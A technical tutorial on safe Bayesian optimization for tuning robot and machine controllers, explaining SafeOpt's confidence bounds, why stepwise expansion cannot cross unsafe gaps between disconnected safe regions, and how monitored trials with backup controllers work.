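# Safe Bayesian optimization across disconnected safe regions

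## Tuning a controller by trial when no trial may fail

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a physical system's parameters through trials on the system itself, while keeping every trial within given safety limits with high probability. Engineers use it mostly to tune controllers for machines such as quadrotors, drive systems and legged robots. A bad setting can break the hardware, and engineers often lack a model accurate enough to tell good settings from bad ones beforehand.

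A robot arm might have to move its hand along a path close to a wall. At each instant, the controller compares the measured position and velocity with their target values and multiplies the differences by fixed numbers, called gains, to get the motor commands. With low gains, the arm lags behind the path. Higher gains usually improve tracking, but they can also make the arm overshoot and hit the wall. The gains at which this happens depend on friction, delays and load, which are hard to model, so the engineer runs the arm, looks at the result, changes the gains and runs it again.

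Bayesian optimization automates that loop when each run is expensive. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) dates the method's first use on robot hardware to 2007, for tuning a walking gait, and reviews 110 papers that have used it to tune real machines. The typical problem has fewer than ten parameters, and a few tens of trials may be enough.

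### The problem

Written out, the task is

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(a) \ge 0, \quad i = 1, \dots, q.$$

Here $a$ is the policy parameters, the numbers that fix the controller's behaviour (for the arm, its gains), and $\mathcal{A}$ is a finite list of candidates, for instance a grid. The objective $f(a)$ scores a trial, say by the negative of the tracking error. Each safety constraint $g_i(a)$ is zero or more when the trial respects the corresponding safety limit. For an obstacle, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, suggest using the smallest distance to it along the trajectory, the sequence of states the system passes through during the trial. The formulas for $f$ and the $g_i$ are unknown, so the only information about them comes from trials, and a trial at $a$ yields one noisy measurement of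 each.

In safe optimization, every $a_n$ that the algorithm tries must satisfy $g_i(a_n) \ge 0$, whereas ordinary constrained optimization requires this only of the final answer. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) describes the difference in terms of a budget of failures. The budget can be fairly large if a failure is a crashed simulation, but it is often zero if a failure breaks the equipment or injures someone. Because the measurements are noisy, the algorithms can guarantee zero failures only with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, for a small $\delta$ that the user picks. This probability covers the whole run, not each trial separately.

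With no prior information, even the first trial could fail. The methods therefore assume a safe seed $S_0$, a set of parameters that the engineer knows from a simulator or experience to be safe before any trial. The seed may perform badly. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a mobile robot with a controller that barely moves it. For the arm, the seed could be a low gain that makes it lag far behind the path but keeps it well clear of the wall.

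### Predicting what a new gain will do

To leave the seed, the engineer needs a prediction for untried gains and a measure of how wrong it may be. A Gaussian process (GP) supplies both. It treats the unknown values $g(a)$ as random quantities that follow a joint normal distribution for any finite set of parameters. The kernel $k(a,a')$ gives the covariance between the values at $a$ and $a'$. For the usual kernels, this covariance falls with distance, which expresses the belief that similar gains produce similar results. Before the first trial, the model predicts zero everywhere, with variance $k(a,a)$. Each measurement moves nearby predictions towards the measured value and reduces their uncertainty, but has almost no effect far away.

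After $n$ trials at $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with measurements collected in the vector $y_n$, the predicted value and its variance at a parameter $a$ are

$$\mu_n(a) = k_n(a)\,(K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} y_n,$$

$$\sigma_n^2(a) = k(a,a) - k_n(a)\,(K_n + \lambda I)^{-1} k_n(a)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $K_n$ holds the covariances between the tried parameters, the row vector $k_n(a)$ holds those between $a$ and each tried parameter, $\lambda$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The measurements $y_n$ appear only in the first formula, so with a fixed kernel, the uncertainty depends on which parameters were tried and not on the measured values.

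From these two quantities the algorithms build a confidence interval

$$\left[\, \mu_n(a) - \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(a), \;\; \mu_n(a) + \sqrt{\beta_n}\,\sigma_n(a) \,\right],$$

where $\beta_n$ sets its width. The lower end is the lower confidence bound $l$ and the upper end is the upper confidence bound $u$.

A small example with invented numbers shows the behaviour. Let the arm have a single gain, and let $g$ be its clearance from the wall in centimetres. The kernel is $k(a,a') = 100\exp(-(a-a')^2/200)$, so that clearances typically vary by about 10 cm and two gains lose most of their correlation once they lie some 20 units apart. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, so $\lambda = 1$. One trial at gain 20 measures a clearance of 15 cm. With $\sqrt{\beta_n} = 2$ the formulas give:

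| Gain | Predicted clearance (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) | Interval (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.9 | 1.0 | 12.9 to 16.8 |
| 23 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 8.0 to 20.4 |
| 26 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 1.3 to 23.5 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 8.0 | −6.9 to 25.0 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 10.0 | −19.8 to 20.2 |

A gain of 30 probably clears the wall, since the best estimate of the clearance is 9 cm. But the interval around that estimate extends below zero, so safe optimization rules out trying it for now. The trial gives almost no information about a gain of 50.

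### What makes the interval valid

An interval of two standard deviations does not give 95 per cent confidence that the arm is safe. That figure assumes the arm's clearance curve is a random draw from the model, but the curve is one fixed function. The figure also applies to only one gain at one time, whereas safety requires the interval to hold at every gain and after every trial at once.

The theory closes this gap with an assumption about the function itself. Each kernel comes with a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at various parameters, $h(a) = \sum_j \alpha_j k(a, a_j)$, together with the limits of such sums. The size of a function in this space is its RKHS norm, and for a finite sum it is

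$$\|h\|_k = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(a_i, a_j)}.$$

The norm is small for functions that vary as gently as the kernel does and large for functions that change abruptly. In the example, a single bump peaking at 15 cm has a norm of 1.5, while a curve that falls from +15 cm at gain 20 to −15 cm at gain 23 has a norm of at least 10.1. Assuming that $\|g\|_k \le B$ for a known $B$ therefore limits how suddenly the clearance can drop between a gain that worked and the next one.

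Given such a $B$, Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) a bound that holds for all parameters simultaneously, where the comparable earlier result covered only a single fixed one. It is now the bound that analyses of these algorithms most often use, according to Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, and it amounts to choosing

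$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The quantity $\gamma_{n-1}$, the maximum information gain, is the most that the best-placed $n-1$ measurements could reveal about the function. With this multiplier, the interval contains the true function everywhere and throughout the run with probability at least $1-\delta$. The result needs no assumption about how the function was chosen. Berkenkamp and colleagues remark that an adversary could have picked it, as long as its norm stays within the bound.

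Much of the safety guarantee therefore depends on $B$. If the true norm is larger than $B$, the interval may be too narrow and the proof no longer applies. If the user cautiously sets $B = 10$ in the example, the multiplier exceeds 10, the lower bound at gain 23 drops below −16 cm, and the model alone establishes the safety of hardly any gain beyond the one already tried. Most practitioners avoid the formula for this reason and because $B$ is hard to know for a real machine. Stenger and colleagues find that most applications instead fix the multiplier at a constant such as 2 or 3. A fixed multiplier can lead to safety violations even under favorable conditions. When Fiedler and colleagues ran a safe optimizer 10,000 times on a randomly generated test function with the multiplier fixed at 2, it violated the safety limit in 2,862 runs.

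### From one safe gain to its neighbours

The original algorithms use a second regularity assumption, which is easier to picture. A function has Lipschitz constant $L_a$ if its value never changes by more than $L_a$ per unit of change in the parameters:

$$|g(a) - g(a')| \le L_a \|a - a'\|.$$

If the clearance at gain $a$ is at least $l(a)$, then at any gain $a'$ it is at least $l(a) - L_a\|a-a'\|$. If this bound is zero or more, $a'$ is safe, even if untried. Suppose that in the example the clearance can change by at most 2 cm per unit of gain. The lower bound of 12.9 cm at gain 20 then implies that every gain up to 6.4 units away is safe. On a grid of whole numbers, one trial is therefore enough to show that the gains from 14 to 26 are safe.

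If the kernel is continuously differentiable, every function with a bounded RKHS norm has some Lipschitz constant, but the user still has to supply its value. A value too small lets the algorithm try unsafe parameters, and one too large makes the search very slow.

### One round of SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, combined these pieces into the algorithm SafeOpt. Their version requires the objective itself to stay at or above a threshold $h$, so that $f(a) \ge h$. This fits one of their test problems, choosing electrical stimulation patterns to treat spinal cord injuries, where a weak response means a harmful setting. It fits a robot less well, because a controller can have a low average tracking error and still overshoot. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method to any number of constraints separate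 from the objective. They called the extension SafeOpt-MC, but later papers often call it SafeOpt too. The objective and every constraint have their own bounds $l_n$ and $u_n$, and each round runs as follows.

1. **Update the bounds.** The algorithm computes the new confidence intervals from all trials so far and intersects each with the previous one. Lower bounds can only rise and upper bounds can only fall, so a parameter that has once counted as safe never loses that status.

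2. **Enlarge the safe set.** The safe set $S_n$ contains the parameters that the algorithm has certified. A parameter $a'$ enters if, for every constraint $i$, some already certified $a$ vouches for it:
$$S_n = \bigcap_{i}\ \bigcup_{a \in S_{n-1}} \{\, a' \in \mathcal{A} : l_n(a,i) - L_a\|a - a'\| \ge 0 \,\}.$$

3. **Find the maximizers.** The set $M_n$ holds the certified parameters that could still be the best: their upper bound on $f$ is at least as high as the highest lower bound on $f$ anywhere in $S_n$.

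4. **Find the expanders.** The set $G_n$ holds the certified parameters whose trial could enlarge the safe set. The test is optimistic. It supposes that a constraint at $a$ turns out as good as its upper bound $u_n(a,i)$ and checks whether the Lipschitz rule would then reach at least one parameter outside $S_n$.

5. **Run a trial.** Among all maximizers and expanders, the algorithm tries the one with the widest interval for the objective or any constraint, and adds the measurements to the data.

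If we consider only the clearance in the example, all gains from 14 to 26 are certified, and the intervals are widest at the two ends. Gain 26 is an expander, since a clearance of 23.5 cm there would certify gains up to 37. Suppose the algorithm tries it and measures 8 cm. The lower bound at 26 rises from 1.3 to 6.2 cm, and the upper end of the safe set moves from 26 to 29. The safe set grows even though the clearance is lower than the model predicted, because the trial removes so much uncertainty.

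The separate set of expanders helps when the safe set has to grow through poor parameters to reach better ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified parameter with the highest upper bound on the objective. On 100 random functions, each with 100 different starting points, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value within 100 trials. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tried low-scoring parameters at the edge of the safe set, so the set did not expand there.

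As the search continues, the widest interval among maximizers and expanders shrinks. Once it falls below a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$, the user can stop and take the certified parameter with the highest lower bound on $f$. Under the assumptions above, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no trial violates a constraint and, after finitely many trials, the recommended parameter scores within $\epsilon$ of the best one that stepwise expansion can reach from $S_0$. The bound on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable parameters and with $1/\epsilon^2$.

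In practice Berkenkamp and colleagues drop the Lipschitz constant, since the kernel already encodes how fast the function may change. They certify a parameter whenever its own lower bounds are zero or more. After the first trial in the example, this rule gives the same range, 14 to 26. The safety proof still holds if the intervals are valid, but the proof that the search explores everything within reach does not. They tested this variant on a small commercial quadrotor that had to move one metre. The algorithm tuned two gains, starting from a sluggish controller, and the range it could choose from deliberately included gains certain to cause a crash. After 30 trials it had found a fast and smooth response, and no trial had fallen below the safety threshold, which here meant performing markedly worse than the starting controller. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one machine, and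 the theorem's guarantee did not apply because the multiplier was the constant 2.

On the quadrotor, stepwise expansion from the starting controller could find the good gains. But when Sukhija and colleagues tuned a robot arm, they found several safe regions, which are connected sets of truly safe parameters separated by unsafe ones. In the example, gains between 35 and 50 might swing the arm into the wall, while gains above 50 hold it so stiffly that it clears the wall again and follows the path better than any gain below 35. If the best safe gain is 60, a stepwise search that starts at gain 20 could get stuck below 35 and never find it.

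## Why expansion from a safe starting point stays in one region

More trials or better sensors would not get the arm's stepwise search past the unsafe gains, because the obstacle is the rule by which SafeOpt enlarges its safe set. For a single constraint $g$, the rule adds a parameter $a$ when some parameter $a'$ already in the set satisfies

$$l(a') - L_a |a - a'| \ge 0.$$

Therefore, if $a'$ is certified, so is every parameter within a distance of $l(a')/L_a$ from it. These parameters form a ball around $a'$, which is an interval when one parameter is tuned and a disc when two are.

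### The certified ball contains no unsafe parameter

Let $b$ be any unsafe parameter, so that $g(b) < 0$. The Lipschitz condition gives

$$g(a') \le g(b) + L_a|a' - b| < L_a|a' - b|.$$

If the confidence intervals hold, $l(a')$ is no larger than $g(a')$, so $|a' - b| > l(a')/L_a$. Every unsafe parameter therefore lies outside the ball.

The ball cannot contain a parameter $a$ on the far side of an unsafe gap. A ball contains the whole straight segment between its centre and any of its points, so the segment from $a'$ to $a$ would put an unsafe parameter inside the ball, and we have just seen that there is none. By the same argument, a chain of safe segments connects every parameter that the algorithm certifies to some parameter in $S_0$. The safe set therefore stays within the safe regions in which the engineer supplied a seed. Using a coarse grid whose points skip a narrow gap does not let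 the algorithm cross it, provided the Lipschitz condition also holds between the grid points.

With several constraints, the argument still works if the same $a'$ passes the test for all of them, because the smallest of the $g_i$ also has Lipschitz constant $L_a$. The published update is slightly looser and accepts a different $a'$ for each constraint. With two or more tuned parameters, each segment might then satisfy only one constraint along its whole length, so the proof does not strictly rule out a crossing. Sukhija and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by requiring a single $a'$ for all constraints.

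The function $g(a) = \cos a + 0.2$ shows the expansion coming to a halt. Its slope never exceeds 1, so $L_a = 1$. Suppose that the seed is $a = 0$ and that the engineer knows $g$ exactly wherever the algorithm has certified it, so that $l = g$. To the right of the seed, the safe set grows as follows:

| Step | Certified up to | $g$ at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.200 | 0.562 |
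| 2 | 1.762 | 0.0096 |
| 3 | 1.772 | 0.0002 |

The radius of each new ball equals the remaining safety margin, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region, at 1.7722. Later steps therefore approach this edge by smaller and smaller amounts. The next safe region runs from 4.511 to 8.055 and has the same peak value of 1.2 in its middle, but no ball from the first region comes near it.

Changing the Lipschitz constant does not solve the problem. With $L_a = 2$, the steps are smaller and end at the same place. With $L_a = 0.25$, which is too small for this function, the first ball has a radius of 4.8 and reaches the second region. But it also covers the whole gap, so the algorithm would classify $a = 3$ as safe and might evaluate it.

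### What expansion can reach at best

Real trials are noisy, so the algorithm never knows $g$ exactly. To state what it can still achieve, Berkenkamp and colleagues define a reachability operator. Given a set $S$ of safe parameters on which the constraints are known up to an error $\epsilon$, the operator adds everything that the Lipschitz rule could then certify:

$$R_\epsilon(S) = S \cup \{\, a \in \mathcal{A} : \text{some } a' \in S \text{ has } g_i(a') - \epsilon - L_a\|a - a'\| \ge 0 \text{ for all } i \,\}.$$

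This is the version with a single $a'$ for all constraints. Applying the operator again to its own result adds the parameters that are two steps away, and so on. The limit of this process is the closure

$$\bar R_\epsilon(S_0) = \lim_{n \to \infty} R_\epsilon^n(S_0).$$

Since $\mathcal{A}$ is finite, the set stops growing after finitely many steps. SafeOpt's optimality guarantee is relative to the best parameter in this final set, which can be far worse than the best safe parameter overall. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) later extends the operator to also add parameters whose trajectories stay among states from which a backup controller can take over.

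Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with high probability, stepwise exploration certifies all of the closure $\bar R_\epsilon(S_0)$ after finitely many trials. A valid lower bound never exceeds the true $g$, so the safe set can never grow beyond $\bar R_0(S_0)$, the closure under exact knowledge of $g$. Both closures lie in the safe regions that contain a seed.

The difference between the two closures matters where the safety margin is small. On a grid with step $h$, the nearest uncertified neighbour of $a'$ is at least $h$ away. To certify it, $a'$ needs

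$$g(a') \ge \epsilon + L_a h.$$

Expansion therefore stops where $g$ falls below $\epsilon + L_a h$, even if $g$ is still positive. In the cosine example with $h = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.2. The closure ends at 1.6, although the next grid point, 1.7, is also safe ($g = 0.07$).

At the edge of a region, this excludes one grid point. It can exclude many more where the parameters between two good areas are safe by only a thin margin. For example, $g(a) = \cos a + 1.1$ is never below 0.1, so every parameter is safe and there is only one region. With the same grid and $\epsilon$, the closure that starts at 0 ends at 2.7, because the function is below 0.2 between 2.69 and 3.59 and no parameter there can certify its neighbour. The second peak, at 6.28, is therefore outside the closure even though it is connected to the seed.

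With two tuned parameters, this becomes a minimum width. In a safe corridor of width $w$ between two unsafe areas, every parameter lies within $w/2$ of an unsafe one, so $g$ is below $L_a w/2$ everywhere in the corridor. If

$$w < 2\left(h + \frac{\epsilon}{L_a}\right),$$

no parameter in the corridor can certify a neighbour, and the guarantee no longer covers what lies behind a corridor of any length. For the arm, with clearance changing by at most 2 cm per unit of gain, whole-number gains and an accuracy of 1 cm, the corridor has to be at least 3 units wide. A finer grid and a smaller $\epsilon$ can recover such a bridge, at the price of more trials.

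### What trials in one region cannot reveal

Sukhija and colleagues show that SafeOpt cannot find a way across a gap, however long it searches and however much data it collects. They call a parameter discoverable at iteration $n$ if it lies in $\bar R_\epsilon(A)$ for some set $A$ of parameters certified by then. Their Proposition 4.4 states that SafeOpt can discover the safe global optimum at a later iteration if and only if it could already do so at iteration 0, so which optimum it can find depends only on the seed.

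For $\epsilon = 0$, the proposition holds because everything that SafeOpt certifies lies in $\bar R_0(S_0)$, and applying the operator to part of a closure adds nothing outside that closure. For $\epsilon > 0$, the proposition is slightly too strong. If the search continues until its intervals are much narrower than $\epsilon$, it can cross a low bridge like the one in $\cos a + 1.1$, where the closure for $\epsilon = 0.1$ stops. But the Lipschitz rule cannot cross a gap in which $g$ is negative, however narrow the intervals become.

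According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024), it is in general impossible to find the global optimum without ever evaluating unsafe parameters. To see why, consider two functions with Lipschitz constant 1. The first is $\cos a + 0.2$. The second is identical up to $a = \pi$, where the value is $-0.8$, and stays constant after that. Trials between $-1.772$ and $1.772$, where both functions are above the safety limit of 0, give the same measurements for both, however many there are and however precise. But $a = 6.28$ is safe under the first function and violates the limit by 0.8 under the second, so an algorithm that has to be safe in both cases can never try it.

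The argument requires both functions to be possible. The Matérn kernel that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their quadrotor allows fairly rough functions, and both functions have a finite norm under it on a bounded range. The squared exponential kernel of the arm example rules out any such pair, because it admits only analytic functions, and two analytic functions that agree on an interval of any length agree everywhere. So the choice of kernel can, in principle, supply information missing from the trials.

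### When the kernel carries information across a gap

The proof about balls and segments does not cover SafeOpt's practical version, which drops the Lipschitz rule and checks only each parameter's lower confidence bound. This version can certify parameters beyond a gap without certifying the gap, if their lower bounds meet the safety threshold.

How confident it has to be is easy to calculate for one exact measurement. Let the measured value be $y$, the prior standard deviation $\kappa$ and the multiplier $m = \sqrt{\beta_n}$. If the kernel gives the values at the tried parameter and at $a$ a correlation of $\rho$, the prediction at $a$ is $\rho y$ and its standard deviation is $\kappa\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The lower bound is zero or more when

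$$\rho \ge \frac{m\kappa}{\sqrt{y^2 + m^2\kappa^2}}.$$

For $y = 1.2$, $\kappa = 1$ and $m = 2$, the correlation must be at least 0.86. The squared exponential kernel $\exp(-(a-a')^2/2)$ falls below this value at a distance of 0.55. At the centre of the second region, 6.28 units away, the correlation is about three in a billion.

Many precise measurements close together allow predictions further away than a single measurement does, because they reveal the slope and curvature of $g$. With a smooth kernel, the model can extrapolate from these across a gap that is short compared with the kernel's length scale, the distance over which the kernel allows the function to change appreciably. Over longer distances, noise soon makes this extrapolation useless, so this version also stays in its region.

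*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in a study of gas turbine combustors, where sound waves and the flame can amplify each other until the pressure oscillations damage the machine. The study uses SafeOpt to tune controllers that damp the oscillations. It also illustrates the method's limits with a test problem that has a single parameter $p$ between 0 and 16. The goal is to minimize one function of $p$ while keeping another below a threshold. This constraint leaves two safe regions, $[0.5, 9]$ and $[12.5, 15]$, and the optimum, $p = 14$, is in the second.

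Their algorithm certified parameters using only the model's bounds, with a squared exponential kernel and a multiplier of 2. Starting from seeds in the first region, it safely found the best setting there, near 7.5, but never reached the second region. Their formula gives an objective of about 101 at 7.5 and about −155 at 14. The researchers point out that a seed near 14 would have been enough to find the optimum. They made up both curves, so the demonstration does not show how often real combustors have separate safe regions, though they think the situation could occur in an experiment.

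A kernel can also connect distant parameters on purpose. In the cosine example, suppose the engineer believes that $g$ repeats with a period of $2\pi$ and uses the periodic kernel

$$k(a,a') = \exp\left(-2\sin^2\frac{a-a'}{2}\right).$$

The correlation between $a = 0$ and $a = 2\pi$ is now exactly 1, so one exact measurement of 1.2 at $a = 0$ certifies as safe both the parameters from −0.56 to 0.56 and those from 5.72 to 6.85. Although the algorithm has run no trials in the second region, it may well run its next one there.

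If $g$ is periodic, this is safe. But if the true function is the one that stays at −0.8, the algorithm will eventually try an unsafe parameter that its model classifies as safe. The safety theorem does not cover this case, because the periodic kernel's function space contains only periodic functions. No trial in the first region could have revealed the problem, because the two functions agree there.

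An engineer who doubts the assumption can weaken it by multiplying the kernel by $\exp(-(a-a')^2/(2L^2))$, which lets the pattern change slowly. The correlation over one period then drops to $\exp(-2\pi^2/L^2)$, which stays above 0.86 only if $L$ is at least 11.3, or nearly two periods. Even with this change, the model certifies the second region after one trial only if the engineer is quite sure that the pattern persists.

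Such a belief may have a physical basis. One of the controllers that Dharmaputra and colleagues tuned records the combustor's sound with a microphone, delays the signal and plays it back through a loudspeaker. A steady 200 Hz tone repeats every 5 milliseconds, so delays of 1 and 6 milliseconds should have nearly the same effect. But the instability's frequency was 180, 200 or 230 Hz, depending on how they ran the combustor. At 230 Hz, 5 milliseconds is 1.15 cycles, so the two delays would act 54 degrees out of phase. An assumption that is sound in one operating condition could therefore lead the algorithm to certify a harmful delay as safe in another.

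Berkenkamp and colleagues use the same mechanism to transfer safety between operating conditions, which they call contexts. They multiply the kernel over the parameters by a second kernel over the contexts, so that the same parameters have similar values in similar contexts. In their illustration, after six trials in one context, the algorithm can certify parameters as safe in another context where it has made none. Data from related tasks can help in the same way.

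Bottero and colleagues also certify parameters from the model alone, so they need a different definition of the reachable set. They start from the seed and repeatedly add the parameters that would be safe for every function consistent with their assumptions. The resulting set depends on the kernel and need not be connected, but with an ordinary kernel, whose correlation fades with distance, it will rarely extend far beyond a wide gap.

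### Where separate regions come from

Baumann and colleagues name linear systems with adjustable parameters as a source of disjoint safe areas, and they found two such areas when they tuned two gains of a real pendulum. A single gain can be enough. Consider a machine whose output responds to commands according to the transfer function

$$\frac{s^2 + s + 5}{s^3 - 6},$$

where $s$ stands for differentiation with respect to time. Left alone, the machine is unstable. A controller measures the output and returns $-k$ times its value as the command. The motion of the controlled machine then consists of terms of the form $e^{st}$, one for each solution $s$ of

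$$s^3 - 6 + k(s^2 + s + 5) = s^3 + ks^2 + ks + (5k - 6) = 0.$$

The machine is stable if all three solutions have negative real parts, because every disturbance then dies out. The Routh-Hurwitz test decides this from the coefficients. For a cubic $s^3 + c_2s^2 + c_1s + c_0$, it requires $c_2 > 0$, $c_0 > 0$ and $c_2c_1 > c_0$. Here, the second condition gives $k > 1.2$, which also satisfies the first. The third becomes

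$$k^2 - 5k + 6 = (k-2)(k-3) > 0,$$

which holds below 2 and above 3. The range of gains therefore splits into four pieces:

| Gain | Growing modes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| below 1.2 | 1 | The machine drifts away |
| 1.2 to 2 | 0 | Stable |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | An oscillation builds up |
| above 3 | 0 | Stable |

A controller with low gain cannot overcome the machine's own instability. Gains between 2 and 3 overcome it but cause an oscillation, which higher gains suppress.

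The region where a search starts affects the result. Suppose the engineer wants the slowest part of any disturbance to die out as quickly as possible. The best gain in the lower region is about 1.28, which gives a decay rate of 0.43 per time unit. Gains above about 30 do better, and the rate approaches 0.5 as the gain increases. A stepwise search that starts at 1.5 can at best find 1.28. The loss is modest in this example, but the engineer can't tell how large it is from the lower region alone.

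Stable and unstable gains can meet only at a gain where a solution $s$ lies on the imaginary axis. A system like this one has finitely many such gains, here 1.2, 2 and 3. In *On the Root Invariant Regions Structure for Linear Systems*, Gryazina and Polyak prove that one real parameter produces at most $n/2$ stable intervals, where $n$ is the degree of the polynomial, and they give an example with exactly that many. For odd $n$, $n/2$ must be rounded up, since the cubic above has two stable intervals.

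If $m$ independent copies of this machine each have their own gain, each gain can lie in either of two stable ranges, and every path from one combination of ranges to another passes through instability. The joint parameter space therefore contains $2^m$ separate stable regions, or 1,024 for ten machines, and a seed gives access to only one of them.

But more parameters can also join regions together. Suppose that the engineer installs a second sensor, which lets the controller add a term $d\,s$ to the polynomial, with an adjustable gain $d$. The third condition changes to

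$$k(k+d) > 5k - 6.$$

With $d = 0.2$, this holds for every $k$, and all values of $k$ above 1.2 are stable. A search over both gains could start at $k = 1.5$ and $d = 0$, raise $d$ to 0.2, raise $k$ past 3, and then return $d$ to 0 without passing through an unstable setting. The two regions were separate only because the original controller had a single adjustable gain.

If the controller measures the entire state $x$ and the engineer can choose every gain freely, the stable gains always form a single connected set. Let the system be $\dot x = Ax + Bu$ with the controller $u = Kx$. By Lyapunov's theorem, $K$ is stabilizing exactly if there is a positive definite matrix $P$ for which

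$$(A + BK)P + P(A + BK)^{\mathsf T}$$

is negative definite. With $Y = KP$, this expression becomes $AP + PA^{\mathsf T} + BY + Y^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T}$, which is linear in $P$ and $Y$. The pairs $(P, Y)$ that satisfy the condition therefore form a convex set, which has no gaps. Since $K = YP^{-1}$ depends continuously on the pair, the set of stabilizing gains has no gaps either.

The proof fails when the engineer fixes some entries of $K$ or the controller receives only part of the state, because such restrictions on $K$ are generally not convex in $P$ and $Y$. Many tuning problems have these restrictions, since people tune only a few of the controller's numbers. Safety also requires more than stability. An arm can be stable at every gain and still hit the wall at some of them, so a connected set of stabilizing gains does not guarantee a connected safe region.

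The length of a trial also affects whether the search finds a gap between the stable ranges. At $k = 2.5$, in the middle of the unstable range, the oscillation grows at a rate of only about 0.014 per time unit. It becomes 15 per cent larger over a trial of 10 time units and takes about 49 time units to double. If the safety constraint measures how close the machine comes to its limits during a short trial, gains between 2 and 3 may all pass. The algorithm can then move from one stable range to the other, but it could also recommend a gain in between, which would be dangerous in continuous operation. Over 500 time units, the same oscillation would grow more than a thousandfold, until the machine hit its limits. To rule out such gains, the engineer has to run longer trials or require the oscillation to shrink during the trial. Either choice restores the gap, which a stepwise search cannot cross.

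## Monitoring a trial and switching to a backup controller

SafeOpt chooses parameters, runs the whole trial and gets back a score and a safety value. Baumann and colleagues point out that this treats a violation as instantaneous, as if nobody could intervene once the controller is running. But a trial on a real machine takes time, so a program that measures a robot arm's position and velocity many times per second can replace the controller before the arm hits a wall.

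Monitoring lets the program try parameters outside the safe set. In the earlier arm example, gain 40 lies in the unsafe gap, so during a monitored trial there the program would have to switch to a backup policy, a controller believed safe from the current state. If a monitored trial at 60, beyond the gap, finishes without a switch, the engineer learns that 60 is safe and can resume stepwise expansion from there without certifying the gains in between.

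### Safe trials with unsafe parameters

Parameters are unsafe if using them for an entire trial would violate a limit. A trial is unsafe only if it actually violates a limit, so a trial can start with unsafe parameters and still be safe.

A simplified arm with invented numbers shows how this works and how early the switch has to come. Let $s$ be the position of the hand relative to its target, in centimetres. The hand starts at rest at $s = -10$, and the wall is at $s = 5$. Under gain $a$ the hand moves according to

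$$\ddot s = -a s - 2 \dot s,$$

where the dots stand for derivatives with respect to time in seconds. A higher gain pulls harder towards the target, but the damping stays the same. For $a > 1$ the hand overshoots, and its smallest clearance from the wall is

$$g(a) = 5 - 10\, e^{-\pi/\sqrt{a-1}}.$$

Gain 5 clears the wall by 2.9 cm. Gain 26 is unsafe, and the hand hits the wall after 0.56 seconds. Now suppose that the trial starts with gain 26 and the program switches to gain 5 along the way:

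| Time of the switch (s) | Distance from the wall then (cm) | Speed then (cm/s) | Smallest clearance afterwards (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | 14.7 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 13.8 | 22.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.15 | 12.5 | 30.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.20 | 10.8 | 35.8 | −1.9 |

A negative clearance means the hand hits the wall. The last chance to switch comes at about 0.14 seconds, when the hand is still 12.8 cm from the wall and the collision is more than 0.4 seconds away. Switching at 0.20 seconds is worse than not switching at all, because the weaker gain pulls the hand back less strongly once it has passed the target.

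So a controller that is safe from the starting state may be unsafe from other states. The decision to switch has to take the whole state into account, not just the distance to the wall. Under gain 5, a hand 10.8 cm from the wall is safe if it is at rest but hits the wall if it is moving at 36 cm per second.

### Defining safety moment by moment

To judge a trial that several controllers share, the engineer needs a limit that applies at each moment. Baumann and colleagues use an immediate constraint function $\bar g_i(x)$, which depends only on the current state $x$ and is zero or more when that state respects limit $i$. For the wall, $\bar g(x) = 5 - s$. The safety constraint is then the smallest value along the trajectory:

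$$g_i(a, x_0) = \min_{t \ge 0} \bar g_i(x(t)).$$

The second argument is the state in which the controller takes over. SafeOpt doesn't need it because all its trials start from the same state. SafeOpt also accepts any safety value that a trial produces, whereas GoSafe and GoSafeOpt require this trajectory minimum.

Sukhija and colleagues call a trial safe if $\bar g_i(x(t)) \ge 0$ at all times and for every limit, whichever controllers produced the trajectory. If the program switches from $a$ to $b$ at time $t_1$, the trial is safe when, for every $i$,

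$$\min\left\{ \min_{0 \le t \le t_1} \bar g_i(x(t)),\;\; g_i(b, x(t_1)) \right\} \ge 0.$$

With a switch at 0.10 seconds, the hand stays at least 13.8 cm from the wall before the switch and at least 1.4 cm afterwards, so the trial's margin is 1.4 cm. This margin is not a measurement of $g(26)$, because gain 26 was in control for only a tenth of a second.

By the same definition, an uninterrupted trial can prove that new parameters are safe. A trajectory includes its starting state, so if $g_i(b, x) \ge 0$ for some backup $b$, then $\bar g_i(x) \ge 0$. If a working backup exists at every moment of a trial, every state in that trial respects the limits. If the trial also ends without a switch, the tested parameters alone produced a safe trajectory.

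This argument holds only if $\bar g_i$ depends on the state alone. A limit on motor force does not meet this condition, because the force also depends on the controller. The tested controller could exceed the limit in a state where the backup would not.

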